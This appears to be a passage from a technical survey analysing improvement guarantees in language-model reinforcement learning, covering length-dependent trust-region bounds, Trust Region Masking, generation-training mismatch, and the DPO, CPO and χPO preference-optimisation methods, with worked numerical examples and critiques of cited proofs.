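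Clipping still has some theoretical support. *Beyond the Boundaries* accepts that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, but notes that it fits the framework of *Mirror Learning*, which has its own improvement guarantee. The performance difference identity shows how such a guarantee can arise. The clipped term is never larger than $\rho A$, and its average at the old policy is zero. If an update leaves the average clipped term at zero or above in every state, the new policy's average advantage is also at least zero in every state, so performance can't fall, however far the new policy is from the old one. But approximate methods seldom meet this condition in every state, which is why Kakade and Langford set out to avoid requiring it.

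Ao and colleagues also limit the ratio, but they replace clipping with a constraint that keeps it between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ for every state and action, sampled or not. In the simplest case, the best policy under this constraint multiplies the probability of each above-median action by $1+\epsilon$ and of each below-median action by $1-\epsilon$, which raises the average advantage in every state or leaves it at zero. The network may be unable to represent this policy, and the guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how closely the network can approximate it. The constraint can even prevent any update to the Gaussian policies common in robotics, as Cho and Xu prove with a control example in which only the old policy satisfies it everywhere. A language model with a finite vocabulary has other policies within the limits, but its training loss includes only sampled tokens.

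## Why the guarantee weakens for long responses

Training usually gives a language model a single reward at the end of a response and doesn't discount it, so the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. The constant in the TRPO bound has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator, which is then zero, so the bound is meaningless. The guarantee of Cai and colleagues contains the same constant, so it doesn't cover undiscounted training either. Because responses have a maximum length $T$, a bound can use $T$ in place of the discount factor, but its penalty then grows with $T$.

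### Small changes at every token

Suppose the toy model from the previous section writes $T$ tokens instead of two, and a response still earns a reward of 1 if it contains exactly one X. An update then raises the probability of X at each token from 0.0001 to 0.001, a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

| Length | Old reward | New reward | True change | Surrogate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
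| 100 tokens | 0.010 | 0.091 | +0.081 | +0.088 |
| 4,096 tokens | 0.272 | 0.068 | −0.204 | +1.445 |

At 4,096 tokens, the old policy writes 0.4 Xs per response on average and the new one writes 4.1. The surrogate evaluates each token after prefixes from the old policy. Most of those prefixes contain no X, so adding one appears to help. But the new policy writes most of its Xs after prefixes that already contain one, where another X ruins the answer. The surrogate gain of 1.445 is impossible, since the reward never exceeds 1.

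An exact identity shows where the error comes from. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios $\rho_t$, and

$$\prod_t\rho_t-1=\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\prod_{j>t}\rho_j$$

Multiplying both sides by the reward $R$ and averaging over the old policy's responses gives the true change in performance, $\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})$. The token-by-token surrogate sets the product of later ratios to 1, which leaves the surrogate gain

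$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big]$$

Each token's error therefore depends on how far the policies diverge over the rest of the response.

### Bounds that depend on length

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* bounds this error in two ways. With $\alpha$ again the largest total variation at any token, and $\xi$ and $\bar D$ the largest absolute reward and the average summed total variation, the maximum-divergence and average-divergence forms are

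$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ G(\pi)-2\xi T(T-1)\,\alpha^2$$

$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ G(\pi)-4\xi\bar D$$

For the maximum form, the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ is at most $2\alpha$. The average distance of the later product from 1 is twice the total variation between the two policies' continuations, and each of the $T-t$ remaining tokens adds at most $\alpha$ to that total variation. Multiplying the two bounds and summing over positions gives the penalty.

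The average form replaces the total variation between continuations with its largest possible value, 1. This removes the factor of $T^2$ but also one factor of the divergence, which is why this bound can never certify an improvement. The average form helps when the divergence is concentrated in a few tokens. The paper describes it as tighter for long responses, but if every token diverges by the same amount, it gives the smaller of the two penalties only when $\alpha$ exceeds $2/(T-1)$, and both penalties are then more than eight times the largest reward.

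No proof can remove the quadratic growth from a bound that uses only $T$ and $\alpha$. In the 100-token example, the surrogate's error is 0.0076, and the maximum form of the bound gives 0.0160. Subtracting ½ from every reward changes neither $G$ nor the difference in performance, but it halves $\xi$, so the bound falls to 0.0080, just above the actual error.

In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a weight for the divergence at each token $t$ that is proportional to $T-t$, the number of tokens still to come. In a 4,096-token response, a shift at the first token weighs 4,095 times as much as the same shift at the second-to-last. Their method, CPPO, allows less divergence at early tokens and caps the average divergence over every prefix. With a cap of $\delta$ on each token and $\delta_b$ on the prefix average, the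 penalty in their simplest case falls from $2\xi T(T-1)\delta^2$ to $2\xi T(T-1)\delta\delta_b$. Setting $\delta_b$ to half of $\delta$ halves the penalty, but it still grows with $T^2$.

The caps in CPPO only decide which sampled tokens contribute a gradient, so the updated policy may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The same is true of DPPO, the method in *Rethinking the Trust Region*. DPPO estimates the divergence at a token either by grouping together all tokens except the sampled one or by tracking the 20 most likely tokens, and neither estimate can exceed the true divergence. Its thresholds are also much looser than the theorem requires. Most of its large experiments with total variation used a limit of 0.2, in some cases with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. At that limit and length, the maximum form allows an error of about 21 million times the largest reward.

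*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* gives a bound with no $T$ in its constant, because it treats the whole response as one action. The bound still depends on length through the divergence, which is summed over all the tokens in the response. Capping that sum at 0.01 nats allows an average of only $2.4\times10^{-6}$ nats per token in a 4,096-token response. In practice, the method mostly clips the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product, with upper limits between 1.003 and 1.005 for one model. Even with a limit of 1.003, a 3,000-token response can become about 8,000 times as likely before clipping takes effect.

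### Tighter bounds from KL divergence

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) call bounds that grow with $T^2$, where $T$ is the response length in tokens, vacuous for long responses in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In their example of a 4,096-token response with a KL divergence of at most $10^{-4}$ nats at any token, the maximum form of the bound allows an error of 1,677 in a reward that never exceeds 1.

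Their improvement comes from measuring prefix drift through KL divergence. The classical proof adds up total variations, so the distribution of prefixes may have shifted by $(t-1)\alpha$ before token $t$. KL divergences add up too, but Pinsker's inequality takes the square root of the total. If $\kappa$ is the largest KL divergence at any token, the shift is at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\kappa/2}$, which grows much more slowly with $t$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and small divergences, this leads to three main limits on the surrogate's error:

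- **Pinsker–Marginal:** $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\kappa$.
- **Mixed:** $2T\sqrt{\kappa K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence of the whole response.
- **Adaptive:** $4\sum_t\bar D_t\min\big(1,\,(T-t)\alpha,\,\sqrt{(T-t)\kappa/2}\big)$, where $\bar D_t$ is the average total variation at position $t$.

All three bounds hold at once, so the smallest applies. Li and colleagues describe the Mixed bound as linear in $T$, but that is true only if $K$ stays fixed as responses get longer. If the divergence at every token is $\kappa$, then $K=T\kappa$ and the Mixed bound is $2T^{3/2}\kappa$, which is larger than the Pinsker–Marginal bound.

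With rewards between 0 and 1, performance can't change by more than 1, so an error bound has to be below 1 to be useful. The table gives the largest $\kappa$, in nats, at which each bound is below 1, assuming the largest total variation that Pinsker's inequality allows. In the last column, the policies differ at only one prefix in a hundred at each position.

| Bound | $T=100$, all prefixes | $T=4{,}096$, all prefixes | $T=4{,}096$, 1% of prefixes |
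|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum form | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ |
| Average form | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $7.5\times10^{-9}$ | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Pinsker–Marginal | $7.5\times10^{-4}$ | $2.9\times10^{-6}$ | $2.9\times10^{-6}$ |
| Mixed | $5.0\times10^{-4}$ | $1.9\times10^{-6}$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ |
| Adaptive | $7.5\times10^{-4}$ | $2.9\times10^{-6}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ |

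The maximum form limits total variation to 0.0071 at 100 tokens and 0.00017 at 4,096. At 4,096 tokens, the new bounds allow about 48 times as much KL divergence as the maximum form when every token diverges, and nearly 5,000 times as much when few do. But even the Pinsker–Marginal limit allows only 0.012 nats for an entire 4,096-token response.

Certifying an improvement requires a surrogate gain larger than the error bound, so requiring only that the bound be below 1 is a lenient test. Li and colleagues' example adds the assumptions that $K=0.01$, that $\alpha=0.005$, and that the total variation between the two distributions over whole responses is 0.05. Their best numerical bound is then 4.1, which is above 1 and therefore vacuous, as 1,677 was. Shifting the rewards by ½ would halve it to about 2. The assumption about whole responses is more informative by itself, because it implies that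 performance can't fall by more than 0.05.

The surrogate gain $G$ in this example is at most about 0.12, far below 4.1. The KL divergence at a token equals the average of $\rho-1-\log\rho$, which is at least $0.307(\rho-1)^2$ when $\rho\le2$ and at least $0.307(\rho-1)$ when $\rho>2$. We shift the rewards to lie between −½ and ½, and subtract from each of these two groups of ratios its average at each prefix (the two averages cancel). Deviations at different tokens are then uncorrelated, so the ratios up to 2 contribute at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{0.01/0.307}\approx0.09$ to $G$. The larger ratios contribute at most $0.01/0.307\approx0.03$.

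The Adaptive bound could be lower than 4.1, depending on where the divergence falls. If all the divergence is in 2.4% of prefixes, each at the permitted maximum and spread evenly over positions, the bound is about 0.6, which is informative but still larger than any possible gain. The bound would be lower still if the changes were confined to the last few tokens, because little text comes after them.

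### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues' algorithm tries to enforce the cap on $\kappa$ by discarding whole responses:

1. The model generates a batch of responses, and the software stores the full next-token distribution at every position.
2. The training software computes the current model's distributions for the same prefixes.
3. At each position, it calculates the exact KL divergence between the two distributions over the whole vocabulary.
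4. If the divergence exceeds a threshold at any position, the whole response gets a weight of zero.
5. The remaining responses supply the gradient, which the algorithm divides by the original batch size before updating the model.

The abstract claims "the first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses. "Non-vacuous" is a matter of degree here, since the maximum form also falls below 1 if the divergence is small enough. The theorem also assumes that the cap holds at every prefix the policy could reach, but the algorithm checks only the prefixes in sampled responses. Suppose the cap fails on prefixes that occur in 0.1% of the old policy's responses. A batch of 500 responses contains none of these prefixes about 61% of the time, and the new policy may generate them far more often.

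Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The bound is valid only if the cap holds at every reachable prefix, and in that case masking discards nothing and the guarantee would hold without it. Masking can therefore disprove this assumption but not prove it. They recommend keeping at least 70% of responses as a diagnostic, although a single rejected response is enough to disprove the assumption.

The check also comes before the gradient step, so if the generation and training software agree exactly, neither it nor PPO's clipping can restrain the first step on each batch. To certify the update, the algorithm would have to measure the divergence again after the step and undo the step if necessary, as TRPO does by trying successively smaller steps. The algorithm also doesn't check whether the surrogate gain exceeds the error bound. In the experiments, the version that limits the largest divergence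 used a threshold of 0.05 nats, which gives a Pinsker–Marginal bound of about 2,600 at 4,096 tokens.

Discarding responses also changes the objective. Suppose each token independently has a 0.05% chance of exceeding the threshold. Then 78% of 500-token responses are kept, but only 13% of 4,096-token ones. An update that loses three correct long answers for every correct short answer it gains would count as an improvement under this objective. Li and colleagues recognise this bias and propose variants that score a response by an average of $|\rho_t-1|$ over its tokens. But an average can stay low despite one extreme token, and the guarantee for their main length-neutral variant still relies on a cap at every reachable prefix.

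They also derive a guarantee without that assumption. Let $G_{\text{mask}}$ be the surrogate gain with rejected responses set to zero, $B$ an allowance for its error, $r$ the fraction of responses rejected, and $D$ the total variation between the distributions of whole responses. The guarantee is

$$\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \ge\ G_{\text{mask}}-B-r-D$$

In this form, the bound can never guarantee an improvement. The true gain on accepted responses is at most $D$, so $G_{\text{mask}}$ is at most $D+B$, and the right-hand side is at most $-r$. The proof shows that dropping the $D$ term repairs the bound, because rejected responses earned at most $r$ under the old policy and so can't lose more than $r$.

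The repaired condition, $G_{\text{mask}}>B+r$, can hold, but with 30% of responses rejected it requires a surrogate gain of more than 0.3. The allowance $B$ is also hard to keep small. Without the assumption about unseen prefixes, Li and colleagues can control $B$ only by capping every sampled ratio, and it then grows exponentially with response length. Even with ratios within 0.1% of 1, the factor for the first of 4,096 tokens is about 59. They add that this result describes what masking could certify in principle, since the algorithm optimises a slightly different objective.

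### When generation and training software disagree

The bounds so far describe two policies, but most training systems involve more. One program generates text quickly and another computes gradients, and they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Li and colleagues trace this to differences in numerical precision and in the order in which the programs add numbers, which affects floating-point sums. They also point to asynchronous systems, where the generating program may be running older weights.

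Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, are especially sensitive because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process a token. In Li and colleagues' example, the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the training software gives it about 0.001. This difference alone produces a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, two million times the table's Pinsker–Marginal limit for 4,096 tokens.

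Li and colleagues use this case to argue that PPO's clipping allows enormous gradients, because it doesn't limit large ratios on tokens with negative advantage. They give the ratio as about 900, but they define it as the training probability divided by the generation probability, which here is about 0.001. PPO would therefore give the token a tiny gradient if its advantage were positive and none if it were negative. The ratio would be about 900 if the two probabilities were swapped, but the generator would then sample the token only once in a thousand times, so the problem is real but much rarer than the example suggests.

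The bounds compare the new policy, as the training software computes it, with the old policy that the generation software ran. If developers deploy the new weights on the generation software, the mismatch between the two programs means that users get a third policy, and none of these bounds covers its performance.

*Rethinking the Trust Region* tested whether a trust region should measure change from the probabilities recorded during generation or from those recomputed by the training software. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve, so a stable method should reach 100% training accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed as the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities grew, despite very small learning rates. A method that clipped ratios relative to the recomputed probabilities also collapsed. DPPO stayed stable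 when it measured divergence from the recorded probabilities, but its KL version collapsed when switched to the recomputed ones. This agrees with the theory, in which $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the data.

The same experiments suggest that training can be stable under a much looser constraint than the theorem requires. Starting from an unstable method, *Rethinking the Trust Region* blocked only those updates on below-average responses where a sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, at most 0.5% of the total, prevented collapse, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. For responses of this length, up to 8,000 tokens, the maximum form becomes informative only at a total variation thousands of times smaller than this 0.5 limit on the change in one token's probability.

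## What the DPO loss constrains and what it leaves free

The DPO loss does not limit how far the new policy moves from the one that generated the data, as a trust region would. For each comparison, the loss depends on the policy only through the margin, $h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)$, so two policies with the same margins have the same loss.

### One number per comparison

Suppose people compare only A and C from the earlier example, where A, B and C have reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and pick A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Because some labels favour C, the average loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 1. With $\beta=1$, the ratio of A's probability to C's must then rise from 2.5 to $2.5e\approx6.8$, but the loss doesn't constrain B's probability.

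| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One minimum | 0.610 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.582 | 0.050 |
| Another minimum | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.582 | 1.140 |

The policy in the last row almost never gives the preferred answer, yet no policy has a lower loss.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a starker version. Their reference policy splits its probability equally between two responses and never produces a third. In the only comparison, the first is preferred to the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$, which is zero whenever $b=0$. A policy that puts 0.1 on the first response and 0.9 on the third therefore minimises the loss. PPO can't find this policy, because the optimum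 of the KL-regularised objective gives zero probability to anything the reference never produces. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

That conclusion relies on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ giving a response zero probability. The theorem behind DPO assumes that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is positive everywhere, which makes the two sets the same. Any policy $\pi_\theta$ that gives every response some probability is then the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective for the reward $h_\theta$. If $\pi_\theta$ also minimises the DPO loss, $h_\theta$ fits the comparisons as well as any reward model could. A reward model that overrated the third response would lead PPO to the same bad policy.

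Unlike DPO, PPO samples responses during training, so its KL penalty acts on an unseen response as soon as the policy starts producing it. Xu and colleagues tested both methods with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses, using comparisons that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some of the missing responses, but PPO still learned the optimal policy.

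### How a preferred response loses probability

If each response had its own score (a logit), a gradient step on "A over C" would raise A's score and lower C's by the same amount, so A's probability would always rise. But in a language model, all responses share parameters. Suppose C is curt, A is polite and B is fawning, and the model has a single politeness parameter $\theta$. The model multiplies A's probability by $e^\theta$ and B's by $e^{2\theta}$, then rescales all three to sum to 1. The loss on the same comparison of A and C now has a unique minimum, at $\theta=1/\beta$.

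| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.327 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | <0.001 | >0.999 | <0.001 |

A becomes less likely from the first step, because increasing politeness favours B more than A. If the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for the other two, training at $\beta=1$ lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.582, but it also lowers expected reward from 0.50 to 0.36 and the KL-regularised objective $J$ from 0.50 to 0.15.

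For a general network, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. A small step of size $s$ along $g_w-g_l$ changes the first log-probability by $s(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l)$. The preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l>\|g_w\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. The margin still rises, because the rejected response's log-probability falls by more. Two worked solutions that differ in a single line may well have similar gradients.

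*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies in which DPO lowered the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses during training. In its own theoretical example, the paper attributes this effect to the limited set of policies that the model can represent. When a model can't adjust each response separately, fitting the comparisons also sets implicit rewards for responses outside the data, and those responses can take probability from the preferred ones.

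### What β controls

The parameter $\beta$ converts log-probabilities into units of reward. The labels set the target margin, and the policy must change the log-odds of the two responses by that margin divided by $\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the change. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes DPO more conservative, but it doesn't cap the KL divergence. In the first table above, two policies with the same $\beta$ and the same loss have KL divergences of 0.050 and 1.140.

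If all the labels for a pair agree, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, so no finite margin minimises it. Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so the labels can't disagree. Training then keeps pushing the margin up unless shared parameters or conflicting pairs prevent it. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps may do more than $\beta$ to limit how far the policy moves.

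Even the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective can give individual responses very different probabilities from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, this optimum can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000.

### DPO against the six conditions

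DPO comes closest to the trust-region conditions at its first gradient step. Suppose the training pairs are independent samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At the start every margin is zero, and the gradient of the average loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-2\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

This follows from differentiating the loss at zero margin, where the weight on each pair is $P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12$, and using the symmetry between $y$ and $y'$. The expectation on the right is the policy's win rate against the reference, so a small enough first step raises that win rate, provided the gradient is exact and nonzero. This result does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. At later steps the pairs still come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the margins are no longer zero, so the identity no longer holds.

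Standard offline DPO compares with the six conditions as follows:

1. **A fixed performance measure.** DPO has one if the measure is its own loss, which a small enough step on the full dataset lowers. The politeness example shows that reward and $J$ can fall at the same time.
2. **A surrogate with the right value and gradient.** The loss has the right gradient for win rate against the reference, up to a constant factor, but only at the first step and only with pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the politeness example, nobody compared B. Expected reward at the start falls by 0.05 per unit of $\theta$, yet DPO raises $\theta$, so smaller steps don't help.
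3. **A second-order error with a known constant.** DPO doesn't supply one, since its derivation covers only the minimum.
4. **Data from the previous policy, or from a known source with good coverage.** In the original recipe, the pairs come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the previous policy only at the first step. The loss contains no weight to correct for the difference later. With a public dataset from other models, the condition may fail from the start.
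5. **A limit on divergence from the previous policy.** DPO has none. The loss doesn't contain $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\beta$ acts only through the compared responses.
6. **Accurate advantages.** DPO uses labels in place of advantages, and a single label records which response won but not by how much. Wrong labels make this worse, as a later section discusses.

Resetting the reference to the current model before each round, and sampling new preference pairs from it, would make more updates resemble the first one. The next section covers methods that change the reference.

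### Does DPO optimise the same objective as RLHF?

The argument for DPO concerns its minimum, which should be the policy that RLHF would have found. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute this. Write $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive if the policy is more likely to produce the preferred response than the rejected one. If $\Delta r$ is the reward gap between the two responses, the closed-form RLHF optimum satisfies

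$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ can still be negative, which means the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response. Yang and colleagues call $\delta_{\pi^*}>0$ the implicit assumption of DPO. Their main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this assumption holds for every pair in the data. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and $\beta=0.1$, they found that 45.5% of pairs violated it.

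The "only if" part of the theorem is wrong. To prove it, Yang and colleagues take a pair that violates the assumption, make $y_w$ slightly more likely than under $\pi^*$, and show that the DPO loss falls. But the calculation never uses the violation, so it works for any pair. It would therefore prove that DPO and RLHF always differ, which contradicts the "if" part.

The proof counts only the label $y_w\succ y_l$, but under the Bradley–Terry model, people give the opposite label with probability $\sigma(-\Delta r)$. With both labels included, the loss for a pair is lowest when the margin equals $\Delta r$, so $\delta_\pi=\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\Delta r/\beta$. This value of $\delta_\pi$ is the RLHF optimum, whatever its sign.

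For example, let $\beta=1$ and $\Delta r=1$, and let the reference policy give $y_w$ a probability of 0.01 and $y_l$ a probability of 0.5. The RLHF optimum still favours $y_l$ by about 18 to 1, and its average DPO loss is 0.582. A policy that slightly favours $y_w$ needs a margin of about 4, which raises the loss to 1.09. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO holds regardless of the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$.

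With one label per pair, DPO and RLHF with a bounded reward model behave differently whether or not the assumption holds. DPO can keep widening the margin for every pair. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and others in which implicit rewards tended toward infinity, and even preferred responses often ended up with almost no probability.

Yang and colleagues also define an "undesirable" set of policies, which have improved on the reference but still favour the rejected response. When a pair strictly violates the assumption, this set also contains the RLHF optimum. They argue that DPO can get stuck there because its gradient shrinks. A pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start of training to $\sigma(\beta\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})$ when the two responses become equally likely. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=-10$, it is still 0.27, which should be enough for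 training to keep making progress. At $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=-47$, about one standard deviation below zero in their data, it is 0.009, and progress could be very slow.

The violation rate is high partly because $\delta_\pi$ compares the probabilities of whole responses, which shrink with every token. At an average of 1 nat per token, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one has a $\delta_\pi$ of about −50, while the average reward correction, $\Delta r/\beta$, was only 0.20. A good policy may give a long, careful answer a lower probability than a short bad one because there are many ways to word a long answer.

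### What the proposed constraint proves

Yang and colleagues' remedy is Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which is unrelated to Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization. It adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_\pi]$ to the RLHF objective, where $\gamma$ now sets how strongly the policy is rewarded for favouring preferred responses. As written, this objective has no maximum, because $-\gamma\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ grows without limit as $\pi(y_l\mid x)$ approaches zero, while the expected reward and KL divergence stay finite.

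The loss that CPO uses in training is better behaved. It subtracts a fixed amount from the DPO margin:

$$m=\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

At the minimum, $\delta_\pi=\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+(\Delta r+m)/\beta$, so a large enough $\gamma$ makes $\delta_\pi$ positive for every training pair, as Yang and colleagues prove. This guarantee doesn't limit the probability of responses outside the data or prevent preferred responses from becoming less likely. For example, a policy would satisfy it with probability 0.02 on the preferred response, 0.01 on the rejected one and 0.97 on a response outside the data.

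The inverse probabilities make the margin $m$ extremely large for long responses. At 1 nat per token, a 100-token response has a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$. With $\gamma=0.25$, the value in the main experiments, $m$ would be about $10^{43}$, and the gradient from each pair would stay at full strength however far the policy had moved. A constant margin, which Yang and colleagues describe as the most practical form of CPO, avoids this problem.

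They also propose a version with a hard constraint, $\delta_\pi\ge\gamma$. That problem does have a solution. They call their result for its loss an "equivalence", but they prove only an inequality, that the trained policy favours the preferred response at least as strongly as the constrained optimum does. They leave experiments with this version to future work.

In their tests, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, against 28.9% for DPO. The difference was larger when they first made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used a fifth of the data for this, CPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.6%, against 17.2% for DPO.

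But another of their experiments suggests that the sign of $\delta_\pi$ isn't the main reason. A baseline that replaces every negative $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ with zero also makes the optimum favour every preferred response, but it reached only 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO with an unspoiled reference. The size of the extra margin probably matters more.

### Coverage and the chi-squared alternative

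Huang and colleagues address responses that are rare in the data. Suppose the pairs come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a reward model fitted to them has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, after removing any constant for each prompt. The average error on responses from another policy $\pi$ could be much larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|\text{error}|\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\text{error}|\Big]\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

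The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is 1 for the reference policy itself and large for a policy that often produces responses the reference rarely does. It can be large even when the policy's KL divergence from the reference is modest. If a policy raises one response's probability from one in a million to one in ten and scales down the rest, the KL divergence is about 1.06 nats, but $C^\pi$ is about 10,000, so the average reward error can be 100 times $\varepsilon$.

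The coverage coefficient equals 1 plus the average squared difference between the probability ratio and 1, with the average taken over responses from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as half of that average, and they penalise both this divergence and KL to keep $C^\pi$ small. Their method, χPO, replaces $\beta\log z$ in the DPO loss with $\beta(z+\log z)$, where $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and clips the resulting margin. The optimal policy can then raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about $1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is about 11, compared with 22,000 under KL alone.

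Their main example has four responses and $n$ comparisons. A safe response has a reference probability of ½ and a reward of ½. Two rare responses each have a probability of $1/2n$, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. The fourth response takes the remaining probability and is worth nothing. With $n=100$, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response, so the data can't show which of the two is the good one. Suppose the fitted rewards get it the wrong way round. At $\beta=0.1$, the two methods then give these policies:

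| Policy | Safe response | Worthless rare response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| χPO | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

Under DPO, every response in the data becomes less likely, including the safe one that people preferred.

This example doesn't establish Huang and colleagues' claim that no value of $\beta$ makes DPO competitive. With $\beta=1/\log n$, or 0.22 here, DPO gives the safe response a probability of 0.83. As $n$ grows, its shortfall relative to always giving the safe response shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate they prove for χPO. To rule out every $\beta$, they use a more elaborate construction in an appendix.

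Chi-squared regularisation protects against responses that are rare under the reference, but not against common ones that are missing from the data. In the politeness example, B has a reference probability of 0.3, and with the same fitted rewards and $\beta=0.1$, χPO also puts more than 99% of the probability on B. The theory assumes that pairs come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a large dataset sampled that way would hardly ever omit such a common response.

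### Why the coverage bound is not monotonic improvement

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that χPO returns and $\mu$ any policy to compare it with. With $\beta$ chosen to suit $\mu$, Huang and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\eta(\mu)-\eta(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^\mu\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here $\eta$ is expected reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model can represent, and $V$ bounds the difference between any two of its implicit rewards for the same prompt. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant and a term for the failure probability. So χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. By contrast, bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in $\Pi$, even when a good policy is well covered.

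The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that response pairs are sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, that the policy class contains the regularised optimum, and that the optimiser finds the minimum of the loss. The bound $V$ must also hold for every response, including unseen ones, but the clipping in the loss acts only on compared pairs. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to corrupted or privacy-protected labels by replacing the log loss with a squared loss on probabilities.

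The bound comes closest to guaranteeing improvement when $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for which $C^\mu=1$, but even then it only limits how much worse than the reference the trained policy can be. The limit is also loose. A network with only 1,000 16-bit parameters has $\log|\Pi|\approx11{,}000$. With $R=1$ and $V=2$, and ignoring the hidden constant, the bound falls below the largest possible loss of reward only after about 2.4 million comparisons. A finer measure of the network's complexity might greatly reduce that number.

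The bound could guarantee an improvement if some policy $\mu$ beat the reference by more than the bound's allowance for $\mu$. But the true rewards are unknown, so nobody can check this from the comparisons alone. Huang and colleagues note a related difficulty in choosing $\beta$, since the best value depends on unknown rewards and coverage coefficients.

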